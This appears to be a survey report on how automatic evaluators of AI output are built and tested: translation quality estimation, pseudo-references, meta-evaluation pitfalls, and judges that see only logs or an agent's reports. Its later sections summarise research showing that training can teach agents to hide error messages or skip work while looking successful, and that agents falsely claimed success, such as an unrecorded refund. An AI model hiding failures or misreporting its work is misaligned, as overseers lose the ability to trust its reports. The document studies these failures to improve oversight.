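The source of a translation determines what a correct version must say, so translation is the best case for dropping references. Quality estimation (QE) scores translations without references in several ways. COMETKiwi processes the source and the candidate together in a network trained on many languages, which lets it relate "lehnte ab" directly to "rejected". Its developers adjust the whole network until its scores resemble human ones. UvA-MT, an entry in the 2025 WMT competition, scores a candidate by the average probability that a translation model assigns to the candidate's words, given the source, and uses no human scores. Another entry, Polycand, also reads two other systems' translations of the same sentence for comparison. LLM judges such as GEMBA need only a prompt.

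These are some of the 2025 results that Lavie and colleagues report for the 14 language pairs with references. YiSi-1, like BERTScore, compares word embeddings. The last two rows are controls that deliberately lack essential information.

| Evaluator | What it sees besides the candidate | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Source | 0.811 | 0.533 |
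| MetricX-25, QE version | Source | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| COMETKiwi | Source | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| YiSi-1 | Reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| Control | Nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Control | Source, but not the candidate | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLM judges were best at comparing whole systems, while simple metrics with a reference were best on individual segments. In QE, a control model that read only the candidate, and so couldn't know whether it was a correct translation, beat COMETKiwi at both levels and GPT-4.1 at the segment level. COMETKiwi's system-level score was barely above that of another control, which gave every translation of a sentence the same score.

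Lavie and colleagues were surprised that chrF and YiSi-1 did so well at the segment level, and they could not fully explain it. Compared with earlier years, the test had harder and longer texts, fewer segments and a wider range of languages.

References may help at the system level partly because developers tuned some translation systems to score well on automatic metrics. Lavie and colleagues recalculated the results for a selection that excluded such systems. The QE version of MetricX-25 rose from 0.681 to 0.747, but the version with a reference rose only from 0.727 to 0.749, so its lead shrank from 0.046 to 0.002. This suggests that the tuned systems had distorted MetricX's scores less when it had a reference. But COMET-22 also uses a reference and gained 0.060 from the same change, so a reference does not reliably prevent this distortion.

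As described earlier, by 2026 Gemini 3.6 Flash could beat chrF at both levels without a reference. In the same WMT results, which *Hy-MT3* reproduces, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well, scoring 0.735 on segments and 0.920 on systems. Weaker evaluators still did badly without a reference. A judge based on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.510 and 0.884, and COMETKiwi only 0.426 and 0.724. These scores can't be compared with those in the table above because WMT had changed its segment-level measure.

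Gain and colleagues want developers to treat QE as the main way to judge whether a translation keeps the meaning of its source, rather than as a fallback when references are missing. The 2026 results support this for strong LLM judges but not for older QE metrics, which use the source too poorly to replace a reference.

### References made without a human

Developers can also use QE to choose a machine translation as the reference, called a pseudo-reference. Kanojia and colleagues built their WMT references this way, and none of their three QE metrics detected the 154 selected documents that appeared to be in the wrong language.

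The agreement between the three metrics was not good evidence that they were accurate. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87 across about 80,000 candidate translations, mainly because all three separated usable translations from broken ones. When the team tested them on pairs of translations that humans had scored in 2025, each metric gave the higher score to the translation humans had scored higher only 56–58% of the time.

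Two attempted repairs also fell short. The team took the three candidates that QE ranked highest and chose the one that most resembled the other two. This reduced the number in the wrong language only from 154 to 87, because when several models had written Russian, their translations resembled one another. The team also asked GPT-5.5 to correct the chosen translations. The first two prompts left 21 and 24 of the 154 in the wrong language. A stricter prompt that named the required language fixed almost all the real cases, but with it GPT-5.5 rewrote more than 98% of the documents to repair fewer than 5%.

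The penalty that removed all 154 relies on a separate language check. Let z(c) be the QE score of candidate c, measured in standard deviations above the average for that document. If software identifies the wrong language with confidence p(c), the candidate's score becomes

z(c) − 3p(c).

Suppose a Russian candidate scores 1.2 and the best Kazakh one scores 0.9. If the software is 95% sure that the first is Russian, its score falls to 1.2 − 2.85 = −1.65, and the Kazakh translation wins. The check works because it adds information that the QE metrics did not use.

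Once corrected, the pseudo-references were surprisingly good for ranking systems. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF on 1,363 segments that also had a human reference. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.83 using the pseudo-references and 0.82 using the human references. The test did not include any of the ten language pairs without human references, where the method is most needed.

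The references also favoured one of the models that had produced them. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the references, so its chrF score partly measured similarity to its own output. It had the highest chrF score of any system, but human annotators placed it only eighth.

### When a reference helps

For a question with one answer, the earlier rule applies: when the judge and the reference disagree, the judge should follow whichever is wrong less often. That rule assumed that the two make their mistakes independently. To allow for shared mistakes, let e be the share of questions on which the reference is wrong, m the share on which the judge's own answer is wrong, and b the share on which both are wrong and give the same answer. Assume that they never give two different wrong answers. Then

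P(the reference is wrong, given that they disagree) = (e − b) / (e + m − 2b).

This is below one half whenever e is smaller than m, regardless of the overlap. But the overlap determines how many errors go unnoticed. The table uses assumed error rates of 5% for the references and 20% for the judge.

| Both wrong in the same way | Judge and reference disagree | Reference wrong when they disagree | Errors that comparing them can't reveal |
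|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 23% | 17% | 1% |
| 4% | 17% | 6% | 4% |

In the second row, the judge and the reference agree more often, but the cases where they agree contain four times as many errors. Reviewing every disagreement would not reveal these errors. When a judge uses its own answer as the reference, e, m and b are all equal, so the two never disagree and the comparison can't reveal any mistakes. A reference written by a related model probably falls in between.

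Language models seem to share many errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev, a cheaper kind of model for making judgments, with three LLM judges. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, Jev made 92 errors. The LLM judges made the same errors in 55.8% of their verdicts on those items, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Some of the shared errors could be mistakes in the human labels, though, because models that agree with each other but not with an answer key are sometimes right.

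Adding judges therefore helps less than it might seem. In the same study, the median verdict of the three LLM judges was never more accurate than the best single judge, and on one set of essays it was 12.8 points worse. This comparison favors the single judge, because it was chosen for its accuracy on the same items. A human reference that is less accurate than a strong model can still be useful for checking that model if the two make mistakes on different questions.

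When a task has many good answers, e has to include every case where following the reference would produce a wrong verdict, even if the reference is correct. For a story or a summary, e could easily be higher than a strong judge's error rate without a reference, while for a finance question with one answer it may be close to zero.

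## How evaluators are tested and what the tests hide

A meta-evaluation tests an evaluator and produces figures such as "the judge agrees with humans on 90% of answers". It uses human labels in place of the ground truth, much as an evaluator uses a reference. These labels can be wrong for the same reasons a reference can, especially if the annotators looked at a reference when making them.

### The steps of a meta-evaluation

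1. The testers choose a set of questions or source texts and collect candidates from several systems.
2. Human annotators score each candidate or mark it right or wrong. They may work from the source, the facts, a reference or some mixture of these.
3. The testers combine the annotators' labels and often drop candidates on which the annotators disagree.
4. The evaluator judges the same candidates.
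5. The testers compare the two sets of judgments, usually with kappa or a correlation.

Secondhand evidence enters at step 2 if the annotators use a reference, because their labels then repeat its mistakes and omissions. Step 3 can also make the evaluator look better than it is. In Krumdick and colleagues' study of finance questions, all three annotators reached the same clear verdict on only 54% of the responses. The team excluded the 14% that had no clear verdict, which were probably among the hardest to judge.

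### What the annotators saw

Three of the datasets discussed earlier differ at step 2.

| Labels | What the annotators had | What "correct" means |
|---|---|---|
| EVOUNA | Question, references and answer | The answer agrees with the references |
| Krumdick and colleagues | Question, checked reference, answer and outside sources other than chatbots | The answer and its steps agree with the reference |
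| Feng and colleagues | Question, answer and whatever they looked up | The answer is factually right |

EVOUNA comes from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), whose authors labelled the answers themselves. Its labels test well whether a grader recognizes an answer that means the same as a reference. They can't show whether the grader is right to reject an answer, and they penalize a grader when it is right and the reference is wrong. EVOUNA marks about half of the answers in Feng and colleagues' sample correct. At the error rates given earlier, 4% of those labels and 30% of the rest are wrong, so a perfect fact-checker would agree with only 83% of the labels, for a kappa of 0.66. A grader that matched every answer to the references as the annotators did would have a kappa of 1.

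Filtering the questions helps only partly. According to *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (2024), EVOUNA excludes questions with outdated references. But it still includes the question about Ohio's largest city, with Cleveland as the reference answer.

Krumdick and colleagues had much better references, because finance professionals wrote and checked them. But the annotators had instructions to enter every grade "as if the reference is correct" and to report any errors in a separate note. The judge's prompt also said the reference "is always correct". If a reference was wrong, the annotators and the judge would therefore tend to make the same mistake, and the test would count it as agreement.

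The effect is easy to calculate. Let h be the share of verdicts that the humans get wrong, j the share that the judge gets wrong, and c the share that both get wrong. With only two possible verdicts, two wrong verdicts on the same answer always agree, so

observed agreement = 1 − h − j + 2c.

Suppose the humans and the judge are each wrong on 10% of answers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of answers (c = 1%) and they agree on 82%. If half of the judge's errors fall on answers the humans also get wrong, they agree on 90%, and if all of them do, they agree on 100%. The judge's accuracy is 90% in all three cases.

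Shared mistakes were probably rare in this study because the team had checked the references so carefully. But the reference also determined how strictly both the annotators and the judge graded. Annotators had to fail a response whose intermediate steps disagreed with the reference, even if its final answer was right. A judge without the reference lacked the steps the annotators were checking against. That may partly explain why a human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa on single responses from 0.46 to 0.59 even for questions it had answered correctly itself. The study is good evidence that a judge with a good reference grades much as experts with that reference do, but it can't be used to measure how often the judge and the experts make the same mistake.

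Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their two annotators no references. The annotators recorded their sources for the 400 answers and used no language models. A third person settled the 44 disagreements without seeing any grader's score. Labels made this way can reveal that a reference is wrong, but they are noisier on the answers that graders disputed, which matter most. The annotators' kappa was 0.50 on those answers and 0.85 on randomly chosen ones. FactForm still had a lower average error than the right-or-wrong judge whether the team sided with one annotator on every disagreement, sided with the other, or dropped those answers.

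Fact-checking can also introduce a shared source of error. FactForm takes its evidence from Wikipedia, and the annotators may have read some of the same pages. If a page was wrong, they could have agreed on a false answer.

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier version of this design that also tests the references. Annotators could use a search engine and didn't know whether an answer came from a model or from the official list, so they could reject an official answer as readily as any other.

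### Whether a reference biases human raters

A translation rater who doesn't know the source language has to judge against a reference translation. Researchers disagree about whether such raters mark down good translations that are worded differently from the reference.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, had 20 native English speakers rate the same 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences. Each rater judged how much of the reference's meaning a translation expressed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters were split into four groups of five, each with a different professional reference. Another five people, who knew Chinese, rated the translations from the source.

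| Raters compared | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Same reference | 0.197 |
| Different references | 0.163 |
| Source, no reference | 0.190 |

The average ratings of the four groups were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. The machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 among raters whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control", but 2.0 among those whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself". Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias raters. They had picked translations whose similarity to the four references varied most, so the effect on ordinary translations is probably smaller.

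Ma, Graham and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2017) and found that the confidence intervals for the kappas were too narrow. The 2016 code had left out too much of the distribution, used only 50 resamples, and drawn them in a way that understated the uncertainty. After they corrected these errors, the intervals for evaluators given the same reference and for those given different references overlapped. The overlap removes the statistical support for the difference in kappa, but doesn't show that the difference is zero.

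Ma and colleagues also dismissed the gap of 0.76 between the highest and lowest group averages, because individual raters with the same reference differed by as much as 0.97. This comparison is unfair, because an average of five people should vary much less than one person's ratings. Within the four groups, the highest and lowest raters differed by 0.55, 0.66, 0.91 and 0.97, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.33 between raters. Chance alone would then typically separate the highest and lowest of four group averages by about 0.3, less than half of the actual gap. The choice of reference therefore probably did affect the ratings, though this estimate is rough and assumes that the groups were otherwise alike.

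However, the effect doesn't seem to come from raters preferring translations that match the reference's wording. Measured by BLEU, the translations shared the fewest phrases with the fourth reference, yet the raters who had it gave the highest scores. The raters who had the first reference gave the lowest scores, although the translations' BLEU against it was nearly the highest. Perhaps some references made the translations' mistakes easier to see.

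Ma and colleagues then ran a better experiment on the same 100 translations and on 70 from English into Spanish. Professional translators who saw the source corrected each machine translation. Crowd workers rated each uncorrected translation twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against its own corrected version. Each score was based on at least 15 ratings. A corrected version differs from the machine translation only where the translator found a fault, so it should cause little bias. If the ordinary reference had biased the raters, the two sets of scores would have differed.

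| Compared with ratings against the corrected version | Chinese–English | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings against an ordinary reference | 0.885 | 0.854 |
| BLEU | 0.399 | 0.588 |

The human ratings hardly depended on which text the raters saw, while BLEU's scores were much further off. Each language pair had one clear exception. In the Chinese set, the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish set, the source was "A straightforward man", the machine wrote "Un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), and the reference had "Un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues accept both Spanish versions as correct. They reasonably consider two cases too few to show a bias, but in both the reference caused a strict error.

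The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Careful raters can mostly see past wording, especially when testers average many ratings, but they can't detect from a reference alone that it is wrong or that the source allows another meaning. The correlations also come from machine translations that varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. A small bias could matter more among today's systems. (Kim and colleagues cite the 2017 paper as extending the earlier finding of bias, but it reports no significant evidence of any.)

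Such a bias could affect claims that machines translate as well as people. For German–English in 2019, WMT's raters compared translations with a reference, so the organizers used a second human translation to represent human quality. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) points out that raters may have penalized this second translation for differing from the first, which would have made it easier for a machine to appear as good as a person. Raters who work from the source, as WMT's professional annotators do when they mark MQM errors, don't have this problem.

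### How averages hide failures

Even with perfect labels, a summary figure can hide where an evaluator fails. Suppose one translation system is 5 points better than another on every segment, and a metric adds a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points to each score. The metric will rank the two translations of a segment correctly only 57% of the time, but its averages over 400 segments will rank the systems correctly more than 99.9% of the time. It is therefore good enough for choosing a system but too unreliable for deciding which translations need correction.

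Easy items can also hide failures. If 100 of 1,000 answers are hard to judge, a judge could get all 100 wrong and still agree with accurate human labels on the other 900.

| | Answers | Judge agrees with humans | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 850 | 94.4% |
| Hard | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

On the hard answers, the judge does no better than chance. A second judge that judged 90 of them correctly would score 94% overall, which looks like a modest improvement.

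Suppose a developer improves a system so that it gets 60 of the hard questions right instead of 40, with no change on the easy ones. If the first judge accepts half of the hard answers at random, it will mark about 50 of them correct for each version. The real gain of two percentage points disappears from the scores, and chance decides which version looks better. Developers usually face this kind of comparison, because a new version tends to differ from the old one mainly on questions that were difficult for the old one.

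### When the systems are similar

A correlation across systems depends on how much the systems differ in quality, so an evaluator can get a high correlation even if it can't tell similar systems apart. Suppose 20 systems fall into four groups of five, with large differences in quality between groups and small ones within them. An evaluator always orders the groups correctly but guesses within each group. Of the 190 pairs of systems, 150 are from different groups, and the evaluator gets all of these right. It gets about half of the other 40 right, so Kendall's tau is about (170 − 20)/190 = 0.79.

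*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in widely used chatbot tests. The paper compared the tests' rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. It then repeated the comparison using only pairs of systems whose test scores differed by less than 2 points (0.5 for MT-Bench), about the size of the improvements reported in recent papers. The last column gives the share of these close pairs that the test ranked in the same order as people did, calculated from tau and ignoring ties.

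| Test | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs | Close pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.869 | 0.196 | 60% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.319 | 66% |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.076 | 54% |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.384 | 69% |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.349 | 67% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.207 | 60% |

People also find similar systems hard to rank, so errors in the human ranking of close pairs probably account for some of this drop. Xu and colleagues acknowledge doubts about Chatbot Arena's reliability. The results also cover only tests and systems from 2024. Still, a developer who reported a 2-point gain on one of these tests had weak evidence that people would prefer the new version.

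*The Progress Illusion* calls AlpacaEval a "reference-based" evaluator, but the answers from AlpacaEval's "reference model" are what this report calls second candidates, not an answer key. AlpacaEval sends 805 prompts to the system under test and to the reference model, a fixed 2023 version of GPT-4. A judge picks the better answer for each prompt, and the score is the share of prompts on which the tested system wins. Nobody assumes that the fixed model's answers are correct, and a good system is supposed to beat them. The study is therefore evidence about how averages mislead, not about wrong or incomplete references.

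The choice of comparison model can still distort the ranking. If it is much better than two weak systems, both lose every time and tie at zero. Xu and colleagues tested this on 55,000 human preferences by ranking systems only on their results against one fixed model. The correlation (tau) with the full human ranking ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 depending on the fixed model, and was lowest for the one AlpacaEval uses. But each of these rankings used only a fraction of the data, which would lower the correlation whichever model was used.

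Trying 20 different comparison models in AlpacaEval did not solve the problem. When the results were grouped by the comparison model's ability, the average tau for close pairs stayed between −0.01 and 0.14. WildBench, which averages results against three models, had a tau of 0.455 for close pairs, compared with −0.43 to 0 when each of the three was used alone. But the published scores contain only 11 close pairs, of which WildBench put eight in the human order and reversed three. WildBench also makes three times as many comparisons, which may explain some of the improvement. When Xu and colleagues mixed comparison models in AlpacaEval without adding comparisons, they found no consistent gain.

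### Checks that expose the failures

The most important check is to label at least some candidates from the source or the facts, with the reference hidden. For short factual questions, this is fairly quick. Feng and colleagues' two annotators reported spending 1,085 minutes on 800 labels, or about 1.4 minutes per label. They checked all 167 of the hard cases, where FactForm and the reference-only judges disagreed, but only 233 of the other 831 answers. Each of those 233 counted about 3.6 times in the totals, so that together they represented all 831.

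Testers should also report strict and lenient errors separately. In the same test, BEM, a model trained to recognize equivalent answers, gave wrong answers an average score of 0.395 and took 0.153 off right ones. The rule that accepts any answer containing a reference gave wrong answers an average of 0.058 but took 0.284 off right ones. A single average would hide that BEM is a poor choice for catching wrong answers and the simple rule is a poor choice for crediting right ones.

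Giving an evaluator a deliberately altered reference, as in the swapping tests described earlier, shows whether it checks the answer or only matches it to the reference. The human labels in such a test must still be based on the original facts, as they were when Krumdick and colleagues gave judges wrong references.

Testers can alter the candidates instead. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026), Eigler, Libovický and Hurych have a language model damage the meaning of good texts by controlled amounts, so that the right order is known without human labels. They then rank metrics by how well each one recovers that order. For question answering in several languages, these rankings correlated at more than 0.9 with rankings based on human judgments. The method is therefore promising for languages with no human labels, but including some much worse metrics can raise this correlation, just as including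 some much worse systems can raise a correlation across systems. The artificial damage may also leave out mistakes that real systems make.

Finally, testers can split the results by whether the judge can answer the question itself, because the overall kappa can be higher than the kappa in either group. Suppose 100 answers are to questions the judge can answer, and 90 of them are right. Another 100 are to questions it can't answer, and 10 of them are right. If the judge accepts every answer in the first group and rejects every answer in the second, its kappa is zero in both, because it never distinguishes right answers from wrong ones within a group. Over all 200 answers, however, it agrees with the humans 90% of the time and has a kappa of 0.80.

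Something similar may have happened when GPT-4o graded single responses without a reference. Its kappa was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on the others, but 0.47 overall. The same effect could also explain the odd total for random references in the earlier table, which may not be a misprint.

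## Judges that see only a log, a caption or a report

The references in the earlier sections could be wrong or incomplete, but the system being judged couldn't change them. When an evaluator works from a description of what a system did, the system can change that description. An AI agent that repairs a program can choose which error messages reach the log, and it usually writes the final report. If developers train the agent on the evaluator's verdicts, they reward whatever makes the description look good. Repairing the program does that, but leaving a failure out of the log may do it too.

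Captions fall between the two cases. A caption describes only part of an image, but the system that answers questions about the image normally doesn't influence the caption.

### Captions in place of images

LLaVA, an early open model that answers questions about images, came out in 2023. Its developers graded it with a version of GPT-4 that could read only text. The judge received the question, a written description of the image, LLaVA's answer and a second answer that GPT-4 had written from the description. The judge scored both answers from 1 to 10.

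Suppose a judge sees only the description "a laptop on a wooden desk" and the question is what stands behind the laptop. The judge can't tell whether "a red mug" or "a blue mug" is right, and it may reject both because the description mentions no mug.

Judges can now read images, so researchers can measure how much worse they do with a caption than with the image itself. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) counts how often a model answers a question about an image when it should have declined. The study's judge works from captions, most of which another model wrote and nobody reviewed. The captioner and several of the tested models belong to the Qwen family, so they might misread an image in the same way.

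To check the captions, the researchers ran the same judge again with the images themselves. The two runs disagreed on 255 of 12,000 verdicts, or about 2%. In 162 of these, only the caption-based run found a failure, and in the other 93, only the image-based run did. The failure rate was higher with captions for every version of the tested model, by at most 0.8 percentage points.

Captions were good enough for this test. They might work less well for questions about small details, such as the color of a mug. The comparison also can't reveal mistakes that the judge makes with both inputs.

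*VisTW* (2025), a benchmark in Traditional Chinese, replaced the image with a reference answer instead of a caption. Adding the image generally brought the judges' scores closer to those of three human annotators, contrary to an earlier finding on another benchmark. A reference answer may leave out more of an image than a full caption, which would make the image more useful to the judge.

### Why training selects what looks best

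*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what happens when evaluators see only part of a system's work. The analysis covers *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. In RLHF, people choose the better of two outputs, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and training adjusts the system to earn more reward.

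The theory uses these terms:

- A *state* is the full situation at one moment, such as which packages a computer has and whether the agent has suppressed an error. A run is a series of states.
- An *observation* is what the evaluator sees of a state. In the example below, it is a line in a log, or nothing.
- The *return* G of a run is the sum of the rewards for its states, according to what the evaluator really wants. It is the ground truth here.
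- The *believed return* G_obs is the return that the evaluator expects after reading the log. It averages the returns of all the runs that could have produced the log, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is.

When the evaluator compares two logs with believed returns b₁ and b₂, the model assumes that

P(evaluator prefers the first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(b₁ − b₂))),

where β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the log with the higher believed return. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference b₁ − b₂, so with enough comparisons a program can work out all the differences. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, and therefore treats them as differences in true return. The reward function it learns is G_obs plus a constant. Training then favors the policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average believed return, which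 is the policy that looks best to the evaluator.

### An agent that hides an error message

In the paper's main example, an agent in a user's terminal has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. After installing the drivers, it can stop or try to install CUDA. A failed installation normally leaves an error message in the log, but the agent can discard the message by adding `2>/dev/null` to the command. The log is then identical to that of an agent that stopped after installing the drivers.

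The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt to install CUDA loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses r more. In this calculation, r is 1, the installation succeeds half the time, and an evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely.

| What happens | What the log contains | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|---|
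| The agent stops after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installs | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error logged | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |

The believed return of −2 is the average of 1 and −5. These are the averages for each policy:

| Policy | True average | Believed average |
|---|---|---|
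| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | (11 − 5)/2 = 3 | (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, even though the evaluator already suspects a hidden failure half the time. If q is the probability the evaluator assigns to a silent log hiding a failure, the log's believed return is 1 − 6q, compared with −4 for a visible error. Logging errors is the better strategy only if q is above 5/6, or about 83%. For any penalty r on hidden failures, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), so the more the evaluator dislikes hidden failures, the less suspicion it takes to prevent them.

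An evaluator who knew that this agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors would set q to 1. The believed average would then equal the true average of 3, and hiding would lose. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knows the policy is never fooled on average. Evaluators are misled when their beliefs lag behind what the agent has learned to do.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

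An evaluator can overrate a run or underrate it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates a policy's runs, counting the other runs as zero, and let E⁻ be the corresponding average for underrated runs. If J is a policy's average true return and J_obs its average believed return, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF selects with the policy that is truly best. They define two failures:

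- *Deceptive inflation*: the selected policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs, so it looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more.
- *Overjustification*: the selected policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J, so it gives up true return while making the evaluator underrate it less.

Their main theorem is that at least one of these failures must occur if the truly best policy doesn't look best and the selected policy isn't truly best. The selected policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly best one, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either E⁺ has risen (deceptive inflation), E⁻ has fallen (overjustification), or both.

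Hiding the CUDA error is deceptive inflation. Half the runs fail, and the evaluator overrates each of those by 3 points, so E⁺ rises from 0 to 1.5. "Deceptive" here means systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the agent intends to.

The same example shows overjustification if the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence hides a failure. Stopping after the drivers is then the best policy, with a true return of 1, but the evaluator believes its return is 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging errors returns 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5 on average, which is also what the evaluator believes. RLHF selects the policy that tries CUDA, because not trying looks like hiding a failure.

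In a second example, the agent has to install NumPy, a Python package. The normal log records only failures, so a successful installation leaves it empty. The agent can also print a long log that proves success, but the evaluator dislikes reading it. With a 50% chance of success and a 1-point penalty for the long log, the best policy is to install NumPy with the normal log, but RLHF doesn't select it. If the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30% chance that an empty log means success, the agent learns to skip the installation, which also leaves the log empty, and get credit for success. Below 30%, it learns to print the long log.

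### What the evaluator's beliefs can recover

Most of the theory's assumptions favor RLHF, such as unlimited comparisons, evaluators who weigh the possible runs sensibly, and training that finds the policy with the highest learned reward. The theorem also assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't hold beliefs about every detail of a complex system. They tested the theory only by simulation, in the two small examples above. In the CUDA example, the trained policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicted.

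If developers knew the evaluator's beliefs, they could account for them when fitting a reward function. The comparisons would then determine the true return up to a constant and what the paper calls the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the returns that leave every believed return the same, and so don't affect any comparison.

Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example, though not in the NumPy example. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons determine only the average value of the two cases. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, returns of 11 for both fit its choices as well as 31 with errors suppressed and −9 without. Training on the second pair would still teach the agent to suppress errors.

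In four simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicts ambiguity in that case too.

Where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns. But someone still has to specify those beliefs, which differ from person to person. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this theory further. Lang and colleagues also mention a more direct remedy, which is to show evaluators some of the runs in full.

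### Agents judged by their reports

The theory does not cover cases where the judge relies on an agent's own account of its work. These cases are common, because many developers have a judge read only the user's request and the agent's final reply.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested such a judge at a simulated customer-support desk. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, each made by inserting a single fault into a correct run. In one type of fault, the agent refunds the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible, and the customer gets the same reply as in the correct run.

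Four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type. This looks like partial success, but the judge flagged the correct versions just as often, because its input was identical. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting a difference:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct versions flagged.

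Δ was zero for all four types. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

The step-by-step judge was much worse at checking the reply. For another type of fault, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the agent's reply. The judge always caught one of the promises but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. The judge was a small model, and a stronger one might do better, but seeing the steps didn't ensure that the judge compared them with the reply.

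### False claims of success

An agent's own statement can mislead a judge even when the judge has the full transcript. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a program had compared the final database with the required one. The agents failed 1,730 times and claimed success in 616 of those failures (36%). In one, an airline's agent told a customer it had changed a booking and refunded $686, but the database had no record of either.

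Five LLM judges read a sample of the transcripts under several prompts. Their best AUROC for separating false claims of success from real successes was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved this with the agent's closing message removed. It scored 0.576 with the message included and 0.632 when given the full requirements of the task.

The judges also rated honest admissions of failure as worse than false claims of success, although both kinds of run had failed. Training an agent on these verdicts would reward it for false claims. Lang and colleagues describe the same incentive, but here the judges had evidence they did not use. A simple classifier, trained on the wording of labelled conversations, reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. When a reviewer could check 10% of the conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge.

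The classifier is useful for choosing which conversations to review, but half of its alarms were false. Its AUROC also fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The classifier depends on how agents phrase their messages, and further training could change their phrasing. All the judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may be harder to fool.

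False claims made up 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the device. They made up 45–47% in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could act. Independent checking may discourage false claims, but Advani had only one domain where the customer could check, and cautions that it may differ from the others in other ways.

### Checking the files, the database or the screen

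A judge with tools can inspect what the agent left behind. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without tools on 516 recorded outputs from 155 tasks, which involved web research, files, databases or office software. For the web tasks, the judge with tools could search for evidence. For the rest, the team replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state and let the judge examine it.

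The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of accepted runs that succeeded) and recall (the share of successful runs that the judge accepted). The last row also includes the web tasks.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, transcript only | GPT-5 mini, with access | DeepSeek V3.2, transcript only | DeepSeek V3.2, with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
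| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| All tasks | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Access helped both models on every kind of task. GPT-5 mini gained the most on PowerPoint tasks and the least on database tasks, perhaps because a transcript of database commands already contains most of what the judge needs.

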